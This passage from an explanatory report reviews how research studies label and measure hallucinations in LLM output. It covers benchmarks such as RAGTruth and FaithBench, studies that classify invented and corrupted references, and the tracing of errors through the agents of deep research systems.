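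Subtle errors are not consistently harder for software to detect either. The detectors that Niu and colleagues tested caught evident errors more often than subtle ones. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) reports a different pattern for a small model that flags words it cannot predict from the source. The table gives the share of wrong text this model caught, measured in characters.

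| | Answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% |
| Subtle conflict | (none in the test set) | 18.3% |
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% |

This detector's performance depends far more on whether an error is a conflict or baseless information than on whether it is evident or subtle, though the figure for subtle conflicts comes from only 339 characters of text. Yamada and Arase suggest that the detector treats conflicts as supported because the source contains closely related text. In one case, a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws, but the model wrote that it had "urged" them. The detector linked the two words but did not flag the error. A sentence with a dropped qualifier also repeats most of the source's wording, so this kind of detector would probably miss it too.

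### Unsupported but possibly true

Niu and colleagues counted a claim as an error if the source didn't support it, even if it might be true. Their examples include the name of a local officer and a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. They reasoned that models often get such details wrong, partly because the models' knowledge goes out of date.

RAGTruth also tags unsupported claims that may be true as "implicit_true", so that evaluators with a more lenient standard can exclude them from the error rate. The tag applies to 13.5% of all error spans, but the share varies by task, from 8% in news summaries to 29% in answers to questions.

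Without such a tag, people and software may apply different standards without anyone noticing. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. They compared faithfulness to the reference with factual correctness, which counts an answer as wrong only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim.

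Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "Shakespeare". Both standards accept "Shakespeare" and reject both "Marlowe" and "Shakespeare, who was born in Paris". They differ on "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford", which is true but goes beyond the reference.

The human annotators judged factual correctness, with a kappa of 0.81 on answers labelled by two annotators. Language models told to judge faithfulness tended to flag more answers than the humans did. Telling the models to judge factual correctness instead brought their verdicts closer to the human ones for most combinations of judging and answering model.

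Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to question answering and accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. A tag like "implicit_true" could still help annotators judge severity in summaries of research.

### FaithBench: unwanted, benign and questionable

RAGTruth's annotators marked possibly true claims with a separate tag. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, made a claim's acceptability to readers part of the main label. Their 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, examined 660 summaries that ten models had written of 66 short passages. They used three labels for errors:

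- **Unwanted:** a clear error that contradicts the passage or has no support from it or from general knowledge.
- **Benign:** a clear departure from the passage that readers would accept, because general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.
- **Questionable:** a change that some people would call an error and others wouldn't.

Under the scheme, describing a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late as "almost 3 hours" late is questionable. Calling *Finding Dory* a film is benign when the passage names only its director and writers. Changing "Penguins cannot fly" to "No birds can fly" is unwanted, as is changing "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat". The last two changes resemble dropped qualifiers, so the scheme can treat dropped qualifiers as serious errors, although it has no separate type for them.

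The benign label is too lenient for summaries of research. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, the passage is "I ate a lot for lunch" and the summary is "Overeating causes obesity". They call the summary benign because the claim is true, but in a summary of a study it would be a causal claim the researchers never tested.

The labels also mix two judgements. "Questionable" means that there may be an error, while "benign" means that there is an acceptable one. Bao and colleagues ranked them on a single scale, from consistent (no error) through benign and questionable to unwanted, and gave each summary the worst label of any span in it. A possible error therefore ranks as worse than a definite but acceptable one.

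Counting different labels can change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of summaries with unwanted errors (49%), but it tied for seventh when benign and questionable errors also counted (84%).

Agreement was lower when annotators had to use the intermediate labels. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for whole summaries.

| Categories | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | 0.75 |
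| Consistent or benign / unwanted | 0.68 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | 0.58 |

Bao and colleagues describe agreement on benign and questionable errors as low but give no separate figures. The values in the table also seem to have been measured after the annotators held a discussion. When they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Radiologists also agreed less on which errors were significant than on how many there were.

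### The effect of choosing disputed texts

Bao and colleagues wanted annotators to focus on difficult cases. They ran five automatic detectors on summaries from a public leaderboard and kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They later removed passages that were too noisy or needed specialist knowledge of sport.

They then tested 12 detectors on the annotated summaries and found balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags and the share of sound ones that it passes.

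This result doesn't mean that detectors are generally no better than guessing. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three of them are right or two are, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%. Detectors that weren't used to select the summaries did little better, probably because the same texts are difficult for them.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of texts can matter. With the same basic instructions, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 85% on RAGTruth's news summaries and 63% on FaithBench. Other differences between the datasets may explain part of the gap.

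The selection probably also lowered agreement among the annotators, because it removed many summaries that were obviously right or wrong. An alpha of 0.58 may therefore understate how well they would agree on ordinary summaries. The selection also makes the models' error rates unrepresentative. Some of the leaderboard's passages were designed to mislead models, such as one that combined a song called "Hourglass" with an unrelated album of the same name.

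### What later researchers did with the labels

RAGTruth is still used partly because it has few alternatives. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset for retrieval-augmented generation with human labels fine enough to test detection token by token (a token is a word or part of one). But many researchers ignore the distinctions between its labels. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, merges all four labels into a yes-or-no label for each response, and acknowledges that this discards an error's type and severity.

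Others have extended the dataset to newer models. In *LEMON* (2026), a language model labelled the new responses. The labelling model was reliable on fabricated facts, and its main fault was flagging sound text.

Tamber and colleagues used FaithBench to build FaithJudge, a method in which a language model judges a summary after seeing other summaries of the same article with human annotations. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the best method without such examples. They calculated balanced accuracy without the summaries that most annotators had labelled benign or questionable (151 of the 750 in their version of the dataset), and they report FaithJudge's verdicts on those separately.

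| Human label | Summaries | Share in which FaithJudge found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

The intermediate labels are evidently somewhat informative, since FaithJudge flagged summaries with these labels more often than consistent ones and less often than unwanted ones. But it could not reproduce the labels. When "benign" was an option, FaithJudge chose it for only 10 of the 84 summaries that people had labeled benign. Counting both intermediate labels as errors would lower its balanced accuracy from 84% to 79%. FaithJudge also needs human annotations of other summaries of the same article, so it cannot check a summary of a paper that has no annotated summaries.

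In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) kept RAGTruth's distinction between conflicts and baseless information but merged evident and subtle errors. They tested 45 measures of a model's uncertainty, some of which use the probabilities the model gave to its own words. For each of three older models, they ranked the measures by how well each one predicted conflicts and baseless information separately, then compared the two rankings.

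When the measures were used to identify responses that contained an error, the rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.61, 0.85 and 0.93. Some of this similarity comes from overlap in the data, because 41 to 59% of the responses with a conflict also contained baseless information and so counted as errors in both rankings. When the measures were used to predict how much of a response was wrong, three of the four ways of scoring them gave negative correlations, between −0.12 and −0.60. An uncertainty measure that predicts fabricated claims well may therefore not work well for misreadings.

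### Labels for scientific text

No dataset from 2026 appears to apply RAGTruth's or FaithBench's labels to summaries of research papers. The nearest equivalent is a check in *SciZoom* (2026), a large collection of papers with short summaries. Two annotators compared 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions with the papers themselves. They rated 91.7% as supported, 8.3% as "partially supported" and none as unsupported. The "partially supported" category could include misreadings, overstated findings and dropped qualifiers, but the rating doesn't distinguish between them.

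*HalluPeer* (2026) covers peer reviews, which, like summaries, make claims that can be checked against the paper. The instructions for creating its categories separate which part of the paper a review gets wrong, such as the method or a result, from how the review gets it wrong. They list fabrication, attribute substitution, unsupported extension and semantic distortion as examples of how. Unsupported extension is close to overstating a finding, but none of the four is specifically about dropping qualifiers.

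*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a scheme for summaries of financial texts. Its ten error types include "omission of qualifiers" and "over-generalisation", and it rates severity separately. However, GPT-4.1 does the labelling. It judges each summary twice, and the summary counts as hallucinated if either verdict is positive. This reduces missed errors but increases false alarms. The labels also don't show whether two people would choose the same error type.

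## Invented and corrupted references

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes two ways a model can get a reference wrong. The model can cite a paper that does not exist, or cite a real paper with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. Two studies from early 2026 disagree about which error is more common. One found that two thirds of false references were entirely invented, and the other found that only 6% were.

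### Two counts that disagree

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 false references from 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, had found these references by scanning 4,841 accepted papers. Its software flagged references it could not verify on the web or in academic databases, and its staff then checked each flagged reference.

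| Category | Share | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | Authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | Real and false details are mixed |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A working identifier leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2% | The reference contains unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" |
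| Semantic hallucination | 1% | The title suits the field but belongs to no paper |

Ansari concluded that language models mostly invent references instead of corrupting real ones.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. Naser asked ten models for papers on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, without letting them search the web. Software then looked up the 69,557 references in three databases and scored how well each one matched a real paper:

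score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Naser counted references with a score of 80 or more as real, called the other 29,028 hallucinated, and sorted those by score.

| Score | Naser's label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% |
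| 30–49 | Distant chimera (loosely based on real work) | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% |

### One reference in both schemes

One of the 100 NeurIPS references lists "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" as a paper by Sprague, Ye, Richardson and Durrett from the 2023 EMNLP conference. The paper exists, but it appeared at ICLR in 2024. The reference leaves out two of its five authors and wrongly adds Richardson. Ansari classified the reference as partial attribute corruption.

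In Naser's scheme, the correct title earns the full 60 points. The two author lists share three of six distinct surnames. Naser doesn't give the exact formula, but this overlap is worth 10 points, or 15 if the software counts the share of cited names that are right. If the wrong year earns nothing, the total is 70 or 75, and the reference is "probable real". If one of the databases lists a preprint from 2023, the year matches too, and the score rises to at least 90. The reference would then count as correct, because the score ignores the venue.

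The score can also make an invented paper look real. Suppose a model makes up a 2021 paper called "Machine learning for structural health monitoring of steel bridges", and a database contains a 2021 paper with the same title except for "concrete" in place of "steel". The two titles contain ten different words between them and share eight, which gives 48 points, and the matching year adds 20. At 68 points, the invented paper is classed as "probable real" even if none of its authors match, though Ansari would probably call it a total fabrication.

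Such cases seem to be uncommon in the "probable real" group. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references, and it classified 71 of the 75 "probable" matches as real, along with 8 of the 75 references that had scored below 65. The check doesn't show whether the "near misses" are corrupted versions of real references, as Naser describes them, or inventions that happen to resemble a real title.

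### Why the shares differ

Differences between the two samples would produce a gap even if both classifications were perfect. GPTZero's software looked for references it couldn't verify, and a corrupted reference with a real title is easier to find than an invented one. Researchers may also have corrected some errors before publishing their NeurIPS papers, whereas Naser kept everything the models produced.

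*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) audited 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences. Its software compared each cited title with a database and sent people only the unmatched titles to check. A reference with a real title and invented authors would therefore never reach a person. An audit of this kind can find invented papers, but it can't show how common they are compared with corrupted references.

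The hallucination rate also depends on the threshold for counting a reference as real. At Naser's main threshold of 80, 42% of all references counted as hallucinated. Lowering it to 65, so that "probable real" references count as real, cuts the rate to 17%. This also changes the ranking of models. Llama 4 Maverick has a higher rate than GPT-5-nano at 80 (33.5% against 23.3%) but a lower one at 65 (11.8% against 17.8%).

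Removing the "probable real" group also changes the mix of errors. Of the remaining 12,089 references, about 74% are near misses, 11% are distant chimeras and 14% are fabrications. The threshold therefore explains some of the conflict with Ansari, but 14% is still far below 66%.

The rest of the gap depends on the definition of fabrication and on the samples. Ansari counts a reference as a "total fabrication" only if none of its details belong to a real work. Naser counts a reference as a "fabrication" only if it doesn't resemble a real work, but realistic inventions usually do. Nobody seems to have classified the same set of references in both ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

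The mix also varies between models. Distant chimeras made up 37% of the hallucinated references from GPT-5-mini and 29% of those from GPT-5-nano, but only 1 to 3% of those from nearly every other model. Naser left out the largest models, and Ansari could not tell which models had produced the NeurIPS references, so neither study shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 invent papers.

#### Overlapping categories

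The percentages also make Ansari's categories look more distinct than they are. An invented title that suits the field fits both "total fabrication" and "semantic hallucination". Ansari gave each reference a primary and a secondary category, and semantic hallucination made up 1% of the primary labels but 63% of the secondary ones. Identifier hijacking made up another 29% of the secondary labels. Some of these went to references whose primary label was total fabrication, although by definition a total fabrication has no real identifier.

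Ansari's coding procedure required a second category for every reference. The result that all 100 references combined several kinds of failure, which Ansari calls a critical finding, is therefore weak evidence about the references themselves. Ansari also did all the coding, and no second coder checked it.

Ansari found that one of the total fabrications, a reference to a paper on depth estimation, also appeared in an early version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. A model may have learned the error from that preprint and repeated it. An annotator who sees only the reference cannot tell whether the model invented it or copied it.

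### HALLMARK: 72 real cases

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test for software that checks references. They sorted 72 false references from GPTZero's list and two other audits into error types they defined.

| Type | Cases | Does the cited title exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented but realistic | 40 | No |
| Real authors, invented title | 8 | No |
| Real identifier (DOI), other details invented | 2 | No |
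| Invented identifier | 10 | Possibly |
| Title wrong by a word or two | 5 | Almost |
| Wrong venue | 4 | Yes |
| Wrong authors | 3 | Yes |

Complete inventions make up 56% of these cases, which is close to Ansari's figure, but the two results are not independent because both draw on GPTZero's list. The sorting rule may also have raised the share. Fifteen references had several faults, and each went into whichever applicable type is hardest to detect. Complete invention is one of the hardest.

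The count in the table also depends on how hallucination is defined. Under the ICML conference's 2026 instructions, a reference is hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. Wrong venues and swapped author lists are excluded. By that rule, the last 12 cases in the table are not hallucinations, and the 10 with invented identifiers may not be either. ICLR's definition also covers "egregiously incorrect" details, while ACL rejects papers for hallucinated references without defining the term.

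Such differences can change which checking software looks best. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger rescored 20 configurations, counting it as a false accusation when the software flagged a real paper whose reference had certain details wrong, such as the venue. Sixteen changed rank, and a different one came first.

Small changes to a title are especially difficult to judge. HALLMARK classes "Attention Is All You Want", a one-word change to the famous title "Attention Is All You Need", as a hallucination that is hard to detect. Naser's formula gives it 40 points for the title, because the two titles share four of their six distinct words. If the authors and year are correct, the total is exactly 80, and the reference passes as real.

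No one has yet tested how consistently people can apply HALLMARK's error types. As a substitute, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger asked three language models whether 132 references were real, and agreement was low (kappa 0.24). The majority verdict was right for 78 of 80 false references but only 17 of 52 real ones. The benchmark itself had wrongly labelled those 52 as hallucinated until an audit corrected the labels. The models also judged only whether each reference was real, not what type of error it contained.

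### What makes a false reference severe

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a rough order of severity in *CiteAudit*, but no numbered levels. For titles, the least severe error is replacing a technical term, followed by rewording the whole title, and then inventing a new one on the same topic. They call errors in two or more fields the most severe form of all.

This order mostly reflects how far a reference departs from the correct one, not how much it could mislead a reader. The MuSR reference is in the most severe group because its authors, venue and year are wrong, but a reader who searches for the title will find the paper at once. A reference whose only error is an invented title is in a less severe group, although the reader may never find the paper it was supposed to cite.

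For academic papers, CiteAudit's software accepts a title only if every content word matches, but it allows abbreviated names and differences in year between a preprint and its published version. Some leniency is necessary because exact matching flags many real references. When Shi and colleagues replaced the language model that makes the final judgement with exact text comparison, the software still caught every false reference, but only 23% of the references it flagged were false, down from 86%.

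They labelled the test data themselves, using a search model to find the evidence, and at least two of them reviewed each label. This is a stronger check than relying on a single coder, though reviewing a label together is not the same as assigning it independently.

### A deliberately narrow definition

In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues searched for false references in computing education papers published since 2021. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained details that were verifiably made up. A reference with missing authors did not count if its other details were right and a reader could identify the paper.

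One reference to a brain-imaging study of programmers, for example, lists only four of the study's six authors. This is a hallucination under CiteAudit's written definitions and in the taxonomy that Denny and colleagues adapted for their first round of coding, but an ordinary mistake under their own definition.

The first round found 225 references with errors in their author lists. Another 239 cited computing education venues but had titles that the software could not match to any paper. Of these 464 candidates, only 30 met the narrow definition. Thirteen of the 30 (43%) were complete inventions, a lower share than Ansari's even though the definition of a hallucination is stricter here. The other 17 combined a real title with false details.

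The search method also affected this mix. All 17 mixed references had at least one false author, but the software selected references with known titles only when their authors looked wrong. It would have missed a real title with the right authors and an invented venue. Among references with unmatched titles, Denny and colleagues checked only those that cited venues in their own field, so the count of 30 is a minimum.

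In the first round, two coders divided 828 references between them and never coded the same one, so their agreement can't be calculated. In the final round, a second reviewer checked every candidate for which the first had found no credible record. This guards against calling a real paper invented, but not against dropping a false reference from the candidates too early.

None of these studies reports how often two people, working independently, assign the same type to a reference error. Until someone measures this, nobody can say whether it is easier to tell invented references from corrupted ones than to tell fabricated claims from distorted ones.

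### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a paper does not prove it doesn't exist. Databases cover different journals, add recent papers late and contain errors. In the first round of the computing education study, the largest group of suspicious references (229 of 828) were correct in the published PDF but garbled in the publisher's database.

Software that treats a missing database match as proof of fabrication will make many false accusations. In the HALLMARK benchmark, GPT-5.1 could look up each reference in several databases, but it wrongly flagged 48% of the real ones, often because a single database had no match. Recent papers were the hardest, and 15 of 18 checkers flagged all 35 real preprints from February 2026 as false.

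Even a much better checker's flags are often wrong when false references are rare. Suppose 2% of references are false, and a checker catches 48% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Among 10,000 references, it would flag about 95 false ones and 490 real ones. Only one flag in six would be right, so a person has to check each flag before calling a reference invented.

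A dead web link may be invented, or it may have once led to a real page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls a dead link "stale" if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has a copy of the page, and "hallucinated" if it has none. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links were dead, but only 3.5% were hallucinated by this definition. A real page that was never archived would count as hallucinated, so the split depends partly on what the archive saved.

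An annotator can avoid much of this trouble by recording separately whether the title exists, whether the authors, venue and year match, and where the identifier leads. HALLMARK keeps a similar record for each reference. Evaluators can then apply a strict or a lenient definition to the same annotations and distinguish "not found" from "does not exist".

### Separate records for the reference and the claim

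A reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the claim it is cited for. Human authors make this mistake in medical journals, as do AI agents in research reports. Ansari notes that a study like his would not detect this error, and HALLMARK excludes it because finding it requires the full text of the cited paper.

The drug X trial shows why one label cannot cover both. Suppose that a summary attaches a reference to each of its claims.

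| Claim | Reference | Record for the reference | Record for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c was 0.4 points lower on drug X than on placebo. | The trial, cited correctly | Correct | Correct |
| HbA1c was 0.4 points lower on drug X than on placebo. | The trial, with a wrong author and year | Corrupted | Correct |
| HbA1c was 0.4 points lower on drug X than on placebo. | A paper that does not exist | Invented | Correct |
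| Patients on drug X had fewer strokes. | The trial, cited correctly | Correct | Fabricated claim |

The last three rows need different corrections, though all three could be called "hallucinated citations." The second and third rows need a new reference, and the fourth needs the claim removed. Software that checks only whether references exist would pass the fourth, which is the most likely to affect a patient's treatment.

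When a reference is corrupted, the annotator should first work out which paper it was meant to cite, then check the claim against that paper. If the title belongs to one paper and the identifier to another, the annotator has to note which one they checked, because a second annotator who checked the other could reach a different verdict even if both agree on what each paper says.

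## Answers drawn from several papers: what experts and automatic checks find

A model that answers a question from several papers can combine them wrongly even if it reads each one correctly. It may merge two studies, credit a result to the wrong paper or fail to mention that the papers disagree. Early research on summaries of medical evidence did not test for these errors, because people had already combined the studies.

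### Medical evidence summaries in 2023

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT summarise Cochrane reviews, which pool the relevant studies on a medical question. The models received only a review's abstract, or part of it, without the authors' conclusions. Six specialists, one for each area of medicine, judged summaries of up to ten reviews each and explained their low scores. Tang and colleagues sorted the explanations into three categories:

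- **Misinterpretation errors** contradict a result or change its certainty. One summary presented evidence about a risk of stroke and death as low quality, when the reviewers had moderate certainty in it.
- **Fabricated errors** are statements that the abstract neither supports nor refutes. One summary claimed that exercise could improve quality of life for people with chronic neck pain, an outcome the review didn't mention.
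- **Attribute errors** add, omit or alter a detail, such as the subtype of dementia or the number of trials.

Only the second category matches a single type used here. Misinterpretation covers misreadings, overstated findings and understated findings. Attribute errors include dropped qualifiers, small inventions and wrong numbers.

When ChatGPT received only a review's objectives and main results, fewer than 10% of its summaries had a factual inconsistency, but it made more errors when it received the longer text. The specialists found no fabricated errors in ChatGPT's summaries and put the figure at 28% for the reviewers' own conclusions. This comparison is unfair to the reviewers because the specialists checked the reviewers' conclusions against the abstract alone, and some of the "fabricated" details appear in the full review.

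The specialists blamed most of the potential harm on misinterpretation and missing information, and none on attribute errors. This is weak evidence that dropped qualifiers are harmless, because the sample was small, only one specialist judged each summary, and both models are long out of date.

### An error schema from scientists

For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, CHI 2026), two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about their own papers. Answering 11 of those questions required more than one paper. A system built on Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, searched the papers and answered the questions. The team then grouped the faults in its answers into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

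| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Misinterprets the paper, contradicts itself |
| Hallucination | Invents terms, numbers or citation details |
| Incomplete answer | Misses the main point, ignores a whole paper |
| Question interpretation | Answers a different question |
| Synthesis issues | Credits a finding to the wrong paper, discusses each paper in isolation |
| Formatting issues | Is wordy, uses the wrong notation |
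| System failures | Doesn't retrieve the relevant passage |

The last category describes a cause, while the others describe the answer. In one case the system wrote that a paper gave no numerical results, although a table on page 8 contained them. Readers can't tell the cause from the answer alone, just as they can't tell from a radiology report why a finding is missing.

#### What a checklist helped scientists notice

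Ten other scientists, all from NASA's Langley Research Center, then tested the schema. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions, three of which covered all three papers. They first commented freely on the system's answers, then went through a checklist of more than 30 questions based on the schema. The table shows how many scientists identified some of the errors at each stage.

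| Error | Unaided | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of a paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Papers discussed in isolation | 8 | 1 |
| Finding credited to the wrong paper | 3 | 2 |
| Whole paper ignored | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The second column seems to count only new discoveries, since all ten scientists had already noticed misinterpretations. The largest change was in invented citation details, such as false author names or journals. Only one scientist had set out to check citations unprompted, and another noticed a mistake because it was in their own name. (The table credits eight scientists with finding such errors with the checklist, although the text names only five.)

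Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that the schema helped experts notice subtle hallucinations as well as citation errors. Their evidence is much stronger for the citation errors. The checklist also asked about invented terms and numbers, but they report no scientist finding new examples of either.

The scientists may have found some of the additional errors because they looked twice. Professional translators who reviewed their own annotations also found many errors they had missed the first time, and no group of scientists in this study took a second look without the checklist. But a second look alone doesn't easily explain why the additional errors were concentrated in citations. The checklist probably pointed the scientists to something they hadn't thought to check.

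A checklist can't prompt people about errors its designers left out. Three kinds of hallucination came up only in the free comments: invented equations, false technical content and false outside knowledge. For example, the system explained a diffractive optic in terms of reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, and the scientist who had asked pointed out that such a device works by diffraction. Evaluators should therefore collect free comments before handing out a checklist. They should also keep the checklist short, because the scientists found this one tiring.

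The study did not measure agreement on individual answers or the severity of errors. While the team was building the schema, the two scientists labelled the answers to their own questions and a model developer labelled all 68. They used 49 labels in total: 20 were used by both the scientists and the developer, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. This comparison shows which kinds of fault each side noticed, but not how often they gave the same answer the same label. In the later test, each of the ten scientists judged answers about their own papers, so no two of them labelled the same answer. The team dropped the label "misleading" from the schema because it describes an error's consequence, not its type. This is consistent with keeping type and severity separate, but nobody then graded how serious the consequences were.

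### Errors specific to combining papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues list four synthesis errors: failing to connect information to the right document, confusing the order of events, giving a disjointed answer, and crediting information to the wrong paper. In one answer about four papers, the system described a theme in "all three papers" but referred to material that appeared only in the fourth.

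Their schema also includes "reference confusion", listed under incorrect answers, for mixing up sources and their content. In practice this is hard to distinguish from crediting information to the wrong paper, so two annotators could easily label the same sentence differently.

A second imaginary trial of drug X shows why errors of combination are easy to miss. The first trial lasted 26 weeks and found lower HbA1c in adults over 65. The second lasted a year and found no difference in HbA1c, but more nausea on the drug, in adults aged 40 to 64.

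| Error | Sentence in a summary of both trials |
|---|---|
| Merged studies | After a year, HbA1c was 0.4 points lower on drug X than on placebo. |
| Wrong paper | Patients over 65 had more nausea on drug X. |
| Hidden disagreement | In a trial of adults over 65, HbA1c was 0.4 points lower on drug X than on placebo. |

Every detail in the first two sentences appears in one of the two papers, so an annotator who searches both papers for each detail will catch the error only by checking that the details belong to the same study. The label can also depend on which papers the annotator reads. The sentence about nausea is a fabrication when checked against the first trial alone, but a misreading when checked against both trials.

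The third sentence is correct. The summary's error is leaving out the other trial, so an annotator who checks claim by claim will find nothing wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' schema has no category for hidden disagreement, but an annotator could record this case as an ignored paper.

Software can detect some cases when a paper pools studies statistically. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a system that writes systematic reviews and scans its own text for 12 patterns of overclaiming. One is a definitive statement made when I² is above 50%. I² estimates how much of the variation between studies' results reflects real differences instead of chance. The paper's example is "Treatment consistently improves", with an I² of 72%. The rule is a useful warning, but it can flag a correct statement, because I² can also be high when every study found a benefit and only its size varied.

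### Tracing a claim through a research agent

A deep research system answers a question by searching the web and writing a long report with citations. It usually divides the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A claim can lose its support at any of these steps.

In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published a method for finding the step. It compares each sentence an agent wrote with the material that agent received. A language model, GPT-5 mini, makes the comparisons:

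1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a "hallucination".
2. It removes any passages that have no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It checks the sentence's own citations. The sentence may have none, or it may lack some that it needs.

If a sentence passes every step, the method finds no error by the agent being tested. To trace an error in the final report, the method starts with a sentence that its cited sources don't support and tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator reported its input correctly, the method moves to the agent that supplied the supporting passage and repeats the test. It stops when it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

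#### Error rates by step

Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for their orchestrators (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5) than for their researchers, while TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout. The table shows the share of sampled output with a mistake, including citation mistakes.

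| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
| Reporter (writes a first draft) | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that condensed one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher summarised several search results together, and 62% of its sentences had a mistake. This suggests that combining sources causes many of the errors, but the comparison isn't controlled. AI-Q's summaries came from a commercial search service and MS-Agent's from GPT-5 nano, so the difference may partly reflect the models.

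The cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The method traced 84.7% of AI-Q's unsupported sentences to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researcher and 0.4% to the searcher. It traced 52.6% of MS-Agent's to the orchestrator and the rest to the reporter, and all of TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator.

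These shares probably understate the earlier agents' contribution to the errors. The method works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if the researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's final errors, 11% of MS-Agent's and 95% of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Most of the other errors were citation mistakes, which make a claim hard to verify but don't necessarily make it false. The "hallucination" label also covers partially supported sentences, so it combines fabricated claims with misreadings, overstated findings and dropped qualifiers, and the method cannot show which of these an agent tends to make.

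Two people independently assigned one of six labels to each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. After a third person settled the disagreements, the method's labels matched the human ones in 76% of cases (kappa 0.62). The method's error rates are therefore reasonable estimates for AI-Q, though about a quarter of its individual labels differ from the human ones. Nobody checked its labels for the other two systems in this way.

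#### How an invented claim acquires a citation

One of AI-Q's reports contained a claim about the US Space Force's plans to share data on objects near the moon. The searcher had invented the claim while summarising several web pages. The researcher repeated it with links to those pages, and the orchestrator reported the researcher's note accurately, so the final report cited real articles that don't contain the claim.

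In another case, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a computer cluster, including commands that don't exist in the official documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague statement about "scheduled bounds". The shorter version is harder to identify as an invention because it omits the false commands that would have exposed it.

Hirsch and colleagues also tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. They either told the orchestrator not to use uncited information or gave it excerpts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes. Each change raised the share of supported claims from about 64.5% to 70%, but the standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the improvement is uncertain. The excerpts also raised the share of citations that supported their claims from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat stronger evidence that removing a layer of summarising helps.

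### Experts who grade research reports

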